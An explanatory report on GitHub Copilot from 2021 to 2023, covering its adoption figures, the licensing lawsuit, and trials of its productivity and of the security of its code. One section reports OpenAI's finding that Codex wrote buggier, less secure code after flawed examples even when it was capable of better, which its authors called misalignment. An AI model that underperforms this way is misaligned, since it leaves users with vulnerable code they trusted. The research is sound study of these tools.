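# GitHub Copilot, 2021 to 2023: launch, adoption, and the first studies of productivity and security

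## How Copilot worked and how it spread, 2021 to 2023

GitHub Copilot is a programming tool that suggests code as a person types. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share source code, developed it with the AI company OpenAI. GitHub opened a free test version in June 2021 and began selling Copilot a year later. Code editors had long been able to complete single names and function calls, but Copilot could write a whole line, a whole function or a set of tests, sometimes from little more than a comment in plain English. It was the first such tool with a very large number of users, so it was a natural subject for early research on AI and programming. Two results from that research are still cited: programmers finished a task 55.8% faster with Copilot, and about 40% of the programs it generated in a security test were vulnerable. Both results describe particular versions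 of the tool, which changed over time.

### From prompt to suggestion

Copilot began as an extension to a code editor. The extension sends text from around the cursor, such as the lines just written and the comments above them, to a language model on a server. This text is the prompt. The model continues it, and the continuation appears in the editor as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept, edit, or ignore. For example, if a programmer types the comment "number of days between two dates" and then the first line of a function, both lines become part of the prompt, and the suggestion will probably be the rest of the function.

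The first model behind Copilot was Codex, a descendant of OpenAI's general language model GPT-3 that was trained on source code as well as ordinary text. (OpenAI's 2025 coding agent, also called Codex, is a different product.) The training data included billions of lines of publicly available code, some of it from public GitHub repositories, according to an OpenAI statement in Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Updates Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' and Codespaces (Online VS Code)* (2021). Codex learned from this data which pieces of code tend to follow which, and it used those patterns to produce a likely continuation of a prompt.

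Much of the engineering went into the prompt. In a post that March, GitHub (2023) explained that models fast enough for live use could process only about 6,000 characters at a time, perhaps 150 lines, so most of a large project had to be left out. Algorithms picked out relevant snippets and comments, ranked and filtered them, and combined what was left into the prompt. The first version of Copilot drew only on the code before the cursor in the current file. GitHub later added matching snippets from other files open in the editor. Its engineers found in tests that even a poor match was better than none, and acceptance of suggestions rose by 5%. A second change, "fill-in-the-middle", let the model also use the code after the cursor, and programmers accepted 10% more of the completions they saw. Both gains are relative, so a 10% increase would lift an acceptance rate of 27% to just under 30%.

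Nothing in this procedure checks whether the code works. The likely continuation resembles what programmers have written in similar places, and a good deal of that code is wrong, out of date or unsafe. At launch, Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot, an AI Pair Programmer, Is Coming to VS Code/Visual Studio* quoted GitHub's warnings that Copilot did not test its suggestions, that the code might not compile or run, and that it might use old versions of libraries. GitHub also reported a benchmark in which its staff deleted the bodies of well-tested Python functions from open-source projects and had Copilot fill them in. Copilot got 43% right on the first try and 57% when it had ten attempts.

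Even code that passes its tests can contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, a function might look up a customer by pasting whatever a visitor typed straight into a database command. It would return the right customer in every test, but a visitor who typed a fragment of a database command instead of a name may be able to read or delete the whole table. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, and a model trained on public code that often contains the vulnerable pattern may reproduce it. When a reader of the forum Hacker News asked on launch day about security bugs in Copilot's output, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, replied that he had not seen any reports of them but wanted to guard against them. The study behind the 40% figure appeared that August.

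In February 2023, GitHub responded with a filter that blocks insecure suggestions and replaces them with alternatives (GitHub, 2023). It uses a language model to imitate tools that search code for known flaws without running it. The filter targets the most common insecure patterns, including SQL injection and passwords written directly into the code. GitHub published no success rate with the announcement. The first security studies tested Copilot without this filter.

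### Releases, prices and changing models

The technical preview, a free test phase with limited places, opened on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2021) said the tool worked especially well in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. At first it ran only in Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft editor. Visual Studio Magazine counted 325 installations of the extension when it reported the launch. On 27 October 2021 GitHub announced support for the editor Neovim and the JetBrains family of editors.

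GitHub made Copilot generally available on 21 June 2022 for $10 a month or $100 a year. People from the preview could continue to use it free until 22 August. It was free for verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects.

GitHub's announcements differ on when the business version became available. On 7 December 2022, GitHub (2022) said Copilot for Business was available to "all businesses" at $19 per user per month. A shorter notice from GitHub (2022) on the same day offered it only to invoiced customers of GitHub Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations. GitHub (2023) opened it to every organisation on 14 February 2023, which is presumably why the trade publication CIO Dive dates public availability to February.

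GitHub kept changing the model behind Copilot. It moved to an upgraded Codex in February 2023. By the middle of that year Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to a footnote in *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), whose first author was by then GitHub's chief executive. In November 2023 GitHub put the stronger GPT-4 into Copilot Chat, a newer part of the product in which programmers ask questions about their code in ordinary language (GitHub, 2023). Results from 2021 and 2022 therefore describe a system that GitHub had largely replaced by the end of 2023.

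### What the adoption figures count

The many figures that GitHub and Microsoft published on Copilot's adoption do not all measure the same thing. The largest early figure, more than 1.2 million developers, counts everyone in the free technical preview over twelve months (GitHub, 2022). According to CIO Dive, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported 400,000 subscribers about a month after sales began. Preview users still had free access until late August, so the lower figure does not mean that two thirds of them had stopped using Copilot.

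Growth among companies was much steeper. GitHub counted just over 400 organisations using Copilot when it opened the business version to all in February 2023. In July, Microsoft (2023) told investors that the number had passed 27,000, double that of the previous quarter. By 24 October, Microsoft (2023) had more than 37,000 organisations and over 1 million paid users. One quarter later, it reported more than 50,000 organisations and 1.3 million paid subscribers. The paid-user counts are the strongest evidence of demand here because someone was paying for the product. The organisation counts are harder to interpret because a firm with three subscriptions counts the same as one with three thousand.

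GitHub also reported how much code Copilot was writing. In June 2022 it put the share at "nearly 40%" in popular languages like Python, counting only files where Copilot was switched on. In February 2023 it gave a lower figure for June 2022, an average of more than 27% of developers' code files, and said that the average had since risen to 46% across all languages and 61% in Java. The 40% and the 27% can both be right, because the first covers selected languages and the second is a general average. For the same reason, the 40% is not comparable with the later 46%. GitHub did not explain in these announcements how it attributed code to Copilot, or how it counted suggestions that programmers accepted and then rewrote.

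The 46% figure is a poor measure of productivity because it counts only text, and typing is only part of a programmer's job, alongside working out what to build, reading existing code and finding faults. If a programmer spent a fifth of the day typing code and Copilot instantly supplied 46% of that code, it would save about 9% of the day, minus the time spent reading suggestions, including rejected ones. The figure can also understate the benefit, since one accepted line may save someone half an hour in the documentation. The 61% figure for Java may reflect only the large amount of fixed, predictable text that the language requires around each piece of logic.

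The acceptance rate is more clearly defined, as the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. It was 26% when Copilot went on sale, according to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*. A year later, Dohmke and colleagues found a rate of nearly 30% among 934,533 users, and it tended to rise the longer people used the tool. They treated acceptance as an indicator of productivity because earlier survey research had found that programmers who accepted more suggestions also felt more productive.

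The acceptance rate is a better measure than counting lines, but it is still indirect, and GitHub could raise it without improving a single suggestion. In one update, the company added a small model to the extension that withholds suggestions when the programmer seems unlikely to want them, based on signals such as whether the last one was accepted. Showing fewer unwanted suggestions raises the acceptance rate even if the accepted ones are exactly the same. A high rate can also be a bad sign. Dohmke and colleagues divided users into five groups by how active they had been on GitHub before they had Copilot. The least active group accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active 26.2%, which the researchers took as a sign that less experienced developers benefit more. It could equally mean that less experienced developers are slower to notice what is wrong with a suggestion. Telling these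 explanations apart requires comparing people working with and without the tool and examining what they produce.

### The licensing dispute

People argued from the first day about whether Copilot could legally be trained on public code. On Hacker News, Friedman wrote that "training ML systems on public data is fair use", meaning that US copyright law allows it without the owners' permission, and that the output belongs to the person using the tool. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to share and change software, called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust". To measure how often Copilot copied its training code, GitHub (2021) searched 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with nearly 300 employees for long overlaps with that code. It found 473, about 0.1%. Most were duplicates, repetitive sequences, standard lists or stock ways of doing a common task.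 The investigator judged 41 to be real recitation, or one for every ten weeks of one person's use. At that rate, a million users would see about 100,000 cases a week. The search ignored shorter overlaps, and the final sorting relied on a GitHub engineer's judgement, although GitHub released the data so that others could redo it. GitHub (2023) reported that less than 1% of suggestions matched public code, with the matches unevenly spread, and introduced a feature that shows where matching code appears and under which licence.

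In November 2022 a group of programmers brought a class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Open-source licences commonly let anyone reuse code on condition that the author's name and copyright notice go with it, and the programmers alleged that Copilot reproduced their code without either. The trial judge dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, as Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of one of the claims before it, which rested on a statute that forbids removing or altering copyright information. Writing for the panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but held that Copilot, as they described it, creates new works that never contained the information and so does not remove it. The court declined to consider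 a further theory about the inputs to training because the programmers had not given sufficient notice of it, as Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported. Two claims for breach of contract remain. The case has not tested Friedman's assertion about fair use, since neither the copyright-information claim nor the contract claims depended on it in the appeal.

Copilot now does more than it did when the programmers sued over it. It still completes code, but GitHub's *Copilot feature matrix* now also lists chat and an agent mode, in which the system carries out a programming task by running commands itself. Users can also choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

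## The experiment that found developers 55.8% faster

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues timed programmers writing the same small program with or without Copilot. The experiment ran from 15 May to 20 June 2022, just before Copilot went on sale. It directly measured Copilot's effect on how long the work took, which acceptance rates and counts of generated code do not. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, one at Microsoft and one at MIT. The result is good evidence that Copilot saved a lot of time on that program, but much weaker evidence about programming in general, where later trials have mostly found smaller gains and one found a loss.

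### The task and the clock

The researchers recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Most were between 25 and 34 and came from India or Pakistan, and on average they had six years of coding experience. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to a control group that worked without it. People who choose a new tool may differ from people who don't, for example by already being faster programmers. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so a large gap between the groups probably comes from the tool.

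Every participant had to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server sends web pages to browsers that request them. This one only had to read a request as text and return the contents of the requested file, or an error code if the file did not exist or the request was invalid. It did not have to handle network traffic. The Copilot group watched a one-minute introductory video. Both groups could search the web and use Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, so the control group worked as programmers ordinarily did in 2022.

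Timing started when a participant created a personal copy of the starting files and stopped when a submitted version first passed all 12 automatic tests, which participants could read but not change. Participants earned more for finishing faster, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The payments gave both groups the same reason to hurry, but they rewarded code that passed the tests over code that a colleague could later understand.

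### What 55.8% means

Participants who finished with Copilot took 71.17 minutes on average, 55.8% less time than the 160.89 minutes taken by those who finished without it. Peng and colleagues also call this a "55.8% increase in productivity", which is a mistake. Productivity is output per hour, and the Copilot group worked about 2.26 times as fast (160.89 divided by 71.17), an increase of about 126%. A 55.8% increase would have reduced the average time only to about 103 minutes.

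The 95% confidence interval for this saving runs from 21% to 89%. Programmers vary a great deal, so two small groups will differ somewhat by chance, and the confidence interval reflects that uncertainty. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. For a task that takes 161 minutes without Copilot, a 21% saving would leave 127 minutes and an 89% saving would leave 18. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that Copilot helped on this task than of how much time it saved.

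The experiment provides strong evidence that Copilot helped at least somewhat. The p-value was 0.0017, meaning that if Copilot made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in only about one in 600 such experiments. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

### How well the result holds up

The average times cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, which was 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the control group. The difference in completion rates was not statistically significant, but the dropouts still weaken the comparison, because random assignment made the full groups comparable, not necessarily the finishers. If the slowest people gave up, and more of them did so without Copilot, the experiment understates the benefit. But if Copilot led some weaker programmers into errors they could not fix, excluding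 them made the Copilot group's average time look better than it should. The published results are not enough to determine which happened.

Five people in the Copilot group had not completed the sign-up and started without the tool, which would, if anything, shrink the measured difference. Four people, all in the control group, took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues report that the result holds without these four, but do not give the new figure. The other 31 finishers in the control group averaged at most 143 minutes, so the saving with the four excluded would be about 50% at most.

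The evidence that less experienced developers gained more is weaker. The p-value was 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and experience was one of eight characteristics tested together. Two others were statistically significant, with larger gains for people who programmed more hours a day and for those aged 25 to 44. With eight independent tests, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will appear significant by luck. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents these differences as promising for people moving into software careers.

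Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledged that Copilot could make it better or worse. Three of the four researchers worked for the companies behind Copilot. This is unlikely to have distorted the times, since participants were assigned to groups at random and a computer recorded their start and finish times. But it could have influenced the choice of task, which is the more serious limitation. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) later objected in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the task, writing a very basic HTTP server, is unrepresentative of most software work and probably resembles a lot of code that the model saw in training.

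Later work citing the figure has not always mentioned these limits. Dohmke and colleagues cited it in a 2023 paper estimating that AI tools for developers could add more than $1.5 trillion to global GDP by 2030. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a version of Copilot built on GPT-4, but the experiment ended in June 2022, when Copilot still ran on Codex.

### Two other studies from 2022

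GitHub's use of the acceptance rate as a sign of productivity was based on a survey in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), by Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, who all worked at GitHub. They emailed 17,420 users of the technical preview and matched 2,047 responses to records of how those people had used Copilot. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". The acceptance rate tracked these ratings better than any other usage measure, but the correlation was weak, at 0.24, and accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings.

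Ziegler and colleagues also recorded whether accepted code remained unchanged after intervals of 30 seconds to 10 minutes. This was less closely related to how productive people felt than acceptance was. That slightly weakens the case for acceptance as a measure of productivity, since accepted code that someone deletes five minutes later has saved little time. About 88% of those invited to the survey are missing from the analysis. The survey also had no control group, so it can identify which Copilot users felt productive, but not whether Copilot was the reason.

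Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, compared Copilot with IntelliSense, an older Microsoft feature that completes single names, and found no clear time saving. Their 24 participants, nearly all students, each did one short Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, with 20 minutes for each. Completed tasks took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense. The p-value was 0.53, meaning that if the tools made no difference to speed, a gap at least this large would still turn up about half the time. Five attempts with Copilot failed, compared with two with IntelliSense. In three of those five, Copilot had produced incorrect code and the participant got lost trying to debug it.

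A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but a time saving of more than half would probably have shown up. Its participants used a Copilot of the same generation as the one in Peng's experiment. The effect seems to have depended heavily on the task and on how often the first suggestion was right.

### Trials closer to everyday work

The largest trials of Copilot took place inside companies that were deciding whether to adopt it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments run between September 2022 and December 2023 at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Peng and Demirer worked on both this study and the freelancer experiment. The companies gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot before others, and the researchers counted pull requests, which are sets of finished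 changes submitted for colleagues to review. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week.

Calculating that figure meant accounting for the many developers who ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. The researchers used the random offer of access to estimate the effect on people who took it up. As a simplified example, suppose the group with access completes 10% more pull requests than the control group, but only 40% of its members use Copilot. If the offer makes no difference to anyone else, the gain among users must be 25%. This method is sound, but it magnifies the noise in the estimate as well as the effect.

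The separate estimated gains were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Cui and colleagues also describe a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate, a 39% fall in pull requests, is too uncertain to mean much alone, but including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

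The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of Copilot users' work, while at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded. Newer and more junior staff at Microsoft seemed to gain more, which somewhat supports the uncertain finding about inexperienced freelancers.

The number of pull requests can rise without more work getting done, for example if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. Google avoided this problem by timing a fixed task, as Peng had. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) started from the HTTP server exercise and designed a task closer to their company's daily work. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers had to add a logging service by editing ten existing files. Half of them used three of Google's own AI features, not Copilot, and took 96 minutes on average.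 The control group took 114.

After adjusting for seniority, hours spent coding and use of AI tools, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. The p-value for this estimate was 0.086, although the simple comparison between the groups was statistically significant. Paradis and colleagues thought the effect was smaller than Peng's most likely because Google engineers differ from Upwork freelancers. But they had also made the task harder and more realistic, so either difference could explain the gap.

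Becker and colleagues, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, came closest to testing AI under real working conditions. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from large, mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Between February and June 2025, most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

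That result comes from a small group of developers who reported their own times, which is less reliable than Peng's automatic timing. They also knew their code unusually well and worked to high standards, conditions in which an assistant has less to offer and its mistakes do more harm. Becker and colleagues said the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere.

### What people thought they had gained

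Peng and colleagues asked participants to estimate Copilot's effect on their productivity, compared the average answer, a 35% gain, with 55.8%, and concluded that people underestimated the benefit. If participants took the question literally, the right comparison is with 126%, and they underestimated it by far more. The control group, which had seen only a one-minute video of the tool, also guessed 35%, so spending an hour with Copilot apparently didn't make people better at judging its effect.

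The developers in the METR trial made the opposite error. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had added 19%. Vaithilingam and colleagues had seen something similar on a smaller scale, with 19 of their 24 participants preferring Copilot despite no clear time saving. One possible reason is that reading a suggestion takes less effort than writing the code, and people mistake less effort for less time. Because developers can either underestimate or overestimate the time saved, no standard correction would turn their survey answers into hours saved.

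### How the picture has changed since 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones. Neither result was statistically significant. The table shows the main trials' results as changes in time. For Cui and colleagues, it converts a 26% increase in pull requests into a 21% reduction in the time each one took, assuming that working hours and the size of a pull request stayed the same.

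| Trial | Work | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One small new program | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Daily work at three companies | −21% (converted) | −32% to −6% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | One task in existing Google code | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Developers' own mature projects | +19% | +2% to +39% |
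| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | Their own projects | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | Their own projects | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the data from its second trial unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI would have sped up the most, so its estimates are probably too low. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. It believes AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it has no reliable figure for how much.

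Michels and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between studies comes from the kind of code involved, with real gains on new code that shrink or reverse in mature projects. The contrast between Peng's toy server and METR's first trial fits this explanation. METR's second trial fits it less well, because the new recruits included people from smaller and younger projects but appeared to gain less than the returning developers. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, given the wide intervals and missing tasks. Michels and colleagues acknowledge that no study in their review was designed to test it.

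By late 2026 METR was trying a fixed task again, but without a group that worked unaided. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, gave participants eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster, and randomly assigned them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the step from one model to the next, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2.3 times in Peng's experiment.

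Researchers have also begun to measure how much finished software the extra code produces. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer and two colleagues found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely reason in data from 718 companies. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the submitted changes needed revision. Some of the time saved in writing code went into colleagues' reviews, which Peng's experiment could not measure because timing stopped when the tests passed.

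## The test that found 40% of generated programs vulnerable

The programs in Peng's experiment had to pass a set of tests, but a program can pass its tests and still be open to attack. Within two months of Copilot's first release, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues measured how often its suggestions were vulnerable in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They asked Copilot to finish 89 incomplete programs, collected 1,689 different results and found about 40% of them vulnerable. This is a reasonable measurement of what Copilot did in situations chosen for being risky, but not an estimate of how much of its everyday output was insecure. Later studies that came closer to measuring that had selection problems of their own.

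### From 89 scenarios to one percentage

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of security flaw. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Each year MITRE lists the 25 types it considers most dangerous. Pearce and colleagues used 18 from the 2021 list, leaving out seven that are hard to detect in a single file of code. For each of the 18, they prepared three scenarios, which are unfinished programs that contain no flaw yet but stop where the obvious continuation could introduce one.

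In one scenario, Copilot had to write C code that safely lists the files in a folder chosen by the user. The obvious way, pasting the folder's name into an operating system command, lets a user run a second command by typing it after the name. All 21 usable completions had this flaw.

The researchers requested 25 suggestions for each scenario and threw out duplicates and code that would not compile. They checked most of the programs with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that scans code for known types of flaw without running it, and judged the rest by hand. Another set of scenarios tested how small changes to the prompt affected the code for one SQL task, and a further set tested how well Copilot wrote Verilog, a language for designing computer chips that is much rarer in public code.

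| Part of the test | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable programs | Scenarios with a vulnerable top suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 types of flaw, in C and Python | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44.0%) | 24 |
| Variations on one SQL task, in Python | 17 | 407 | 152 (37.3%) | 4 |
| Hardware designs, in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28.3%) | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 1,689 | 685 (40.6%) | 35 |

The paper prints 40.73% for the total, slightly more than its own counts give.

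The share of vulnerable programs varied widely by type of flaw. Only 12 of 63 programs were open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other visitors' browsers then run. In the three scenarios on null pointers, 58 of 66 were vulnerable, typically because the program requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded. Flaws like this help explain why 50% of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python ones, since C programmers must manage much of the memory themselves. The two languages mostly had different scenarios, so the gap does not show that Copilot was worse at C on the same task.

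Copilot ranked its suggestions by a confidence score. The top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 35 of the 89 scenarios, or 39%, so accepting it was hardly safer than picking one at random.

### The effect of the surrounding code

The best evidence on why Copilot wrote insecure code comes from variations on one SQL task. The original prompt was part of a small web application, with a comment asking for a function that removes an email address from all subscriptions in a database. A safe function sends the address to the database separately instead of pasting it into the command. The researchers changed one thing in the prompt at a time and counted the unsafe results.

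| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| A safe SQL function added above | 0 of 18 |
| An unsafe SQL function added above | 17 of 18 |
| "in a secure manner" added to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| A note added: "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
| Spelling mistakes throughout | 13 of 23 |
| A well-known Python programmer named as author | 4 of 25 |
| Pearce named as author | 11 of 24 |

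Copilot never produced the flaw when the file contained a single safe function, and almost always did when that function was unsafe. When a comment asked for secure code, the number of vulnerable programs rose from 6 to 10, but a difference that small could easily be chance, as could most of the other differences in the table. With at most 25 programs per prompt, only the neighbouring function had an effect large enough to be confident about.

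One would expect this from a model that continues text in the most likely way, because a file that pastes user input into one database command will probably do it again in the next. Codex had not learned to treat a comment as an instruction. The same explanation fits another group of scenarios. When Copilot had to write code to check whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 programs contained a password or other credential written into the code, but only 1 of 22 did when the prompt already loaded the database password from outside the program.

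OpenAI's researchers had predicted this behaviour a month earlier in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), the paper that introduced Codex. They argued that the model would continue insecure code with insecure code even if it was capable of better, and tested the idea with ordinary bugs. They gave Codex 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three other problems with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong, for example by counting one item too few. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong solutions. Instructing it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

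Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that the model could do what the user wanted but didn't. They thought confusion caused by the buggy examples was unlikely to explain much, because such bugs are common in public code. More worryingly, the gap in results between good and bad prompts widened as the models got larger, which suggested that greater capability alone would not solve the problem. In a separate test, Codex models of several sizes often chose clearly insecure settings for encryption. They called for a larger study of common security flaws, and Pearce and colleagues carried one out.

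The effect can be much stronger when the mistake is in the function the model has to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four other models on problems with partly written solutions. The models solved 41% to 55% of the problems when the existing code was sound, but only 0.5% to 3% when it contained a potential bug, which was worse than the 4% to 9% they solved with no existing code.

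Current systems still write less secure code when the code around it is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), this was true of all five AI agents tested on existing C and C++ projects, including those using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But instructions seem to work better than they did in 2021. A general reminder to follow good security practice substantially improved the server programs that three of the agents wrote from scratch.

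### What the 40% does not measure

Pearce and colleagues wrote their scenarios to invite flaws. Much everyday code, such as code that sorts a list or calculates an average, offers little opportunity for most of these flaws, and a random sample of Copilot's output would have contained plenty of it. Later papers have not always made clear that the 40% figure applies only to the study's scenarios. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) cites the study as showing that Copilot "generates vulnerable code about 40% of the time".

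The percentage also depends on the mix of scenarios. The SQL variations supply almost a quarter of the programs, and without them and the Verilog designs the figure would have been 44%. Including low-ranked suggestions made little difference, since the top-ranked ones failed about as often. A more serious gap is that no human programmers completed the same scenarios, so the test can't show whether Copilot writes vulnerable code more or less often than people do.

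Some of the marking rules lowered the count of vulnerable programs. The researchers checked each program only for the flaw its scenario targeted, so a login page that stored passwords badly would still pass a test for SQL injection. They also marked unfinished code leniently. If Copilot assembled an unsafe database command but stopped before the line that would send it, they counted the program as safe.

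Other rules could raise the count, because the researchers counted flaws without checking whether an attacker could exploit them. In one scenario Copilot converts three random numbers to text, and its top suggestion reserves 32 characters for each. Pearce and colleagues marked this as vulnerable because the largest number of that type needs 48 characters. But the random numbers in the prompt come from a function that, on the Linux system they used, never returns a number above about 2.1 billion. A number that size needs only 18 characters, so the text could not overflow its space in that program. The researchers acknowledged that CodeQL might have flagged some harmless code, but the published counts do not show how much.

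### Repeating the test on a newer Copilot

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the main Python scenarios with a 2023 version of the tool. They reported that the share of vulnerable programs had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%, but they also give the figures as 35.35% and 25.06%. The two 2023 figures differ because they divided the same 112 vulnerable programs by 411 in one place and by 447 in another. The 36.5% is slightly too low because their table lists 1 vulnerable program of 22 for a scenario where Pearce's original study has 11 of 21. Pearce's counts give 38.4% for Python.

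The two teams marked the programs differently, so the fall from 38% to 27% does not establish a real improvement. Pearce and colleagues counted an outdated method of protecting stored passwords as a flaw, while Majdinasab and colleagues did not consider the strength of the method. For the three scenarios on hard-coded credentials and one on unpacking archive files, the original CodeQL searches no longer worked with the new version, so the second team used different ones. All of the measured improvement comes from the seven scenarios affected by these changes. Without them, the published counts give 34% vulnerable in the original (149 of 438) and 35% in the replication (109 of 312).

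Some of that improvement may still be real. Majdinasab and colleagues noticed that Copilot's top suggestions now protected passwords with stronger methods. They also pointed to the filter that GitHub had introduced in February 2023. The replication found no hard-coded credentials in 47 programs, which is consistent with the filter working. The filter was also supposed to block SQL injection, but it evidently missed many simple cases. In the replication, 23 of 52 programs were still open to SQL injection, and in one scenario the count rose from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27.

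### Comparisons with human programmers

Asare and colleagues tried to supply the missing human baseline. They took 153 cases in which programmers had introduced a vulnerability into an open-source C or C++ project and later fixed it. In each case, they deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then had Copilot continue. Copilot repeated the original flaw in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the eventual fix in 39 (25%). In the other 63, it wrote something else, and the researchers did not determine whether that code was secure. They concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

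The conclusion doesn't follow, because the humans had failed in all 153 cases. Suppose two programmers each make a mistake in 10% of places, independently of each other. If a researcher looks only at the places where the first one made a mistake, the second will have made one in 10% of them and will look ten times better. Copilot would have done better than the humans in this study even if it generally made mistakes at least as often as they did. Some of the code may also have been in its training data, since the projects were public.

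A recent comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), has the opposite bias because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier AI models had failed. Anthropic's Claude produced vulnerable code on 30.2% of the 600 tasks, compared with 22.7% for human-written code. The difference was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%) but not statistically significant in Java. Claude was not one of the earlier models, but it repeated the expected type of mistake on 63% of the tasks, so the choice of tasks probably put it at a disadvantage, and the gap may well be smaller on ordinary work.

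### Copilot's code in real projects

*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined code that programmers had kept. The researchers searched GitHub for Python and JavaScript files whose owners said an AI tool had written some or all of the code, and found 733 examples, 672 of them from Copilot. In the latest version, from 2025, scanning tools and a manual check found security weaknesses in 200 of the 733 examples, or 27.3%. An earlier version gave about 36%, which other papers still cite. The match with the replication's 27.3% is a coincidence, since Fu and colleagues used different code and looked for every type of flaw.

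This sample is closer to everyday use than artificial scenarios are, but the study defines a weakness broadly. The most common weakness, with 114 of the 628 findings, was predictable random numbers. These are dangerous when a program uses them to generate passwords or encryption keys, but they usually make no difference in a game. The list of weaknesses also includes code that can never run. The sample may also be unusual, because most programmers do not label their AI-generated code and most of the projects were small, with few users. Without human-written code from similar projects for comparison, the 27.3% figure does not establish whether Copilot made the projects less secure.

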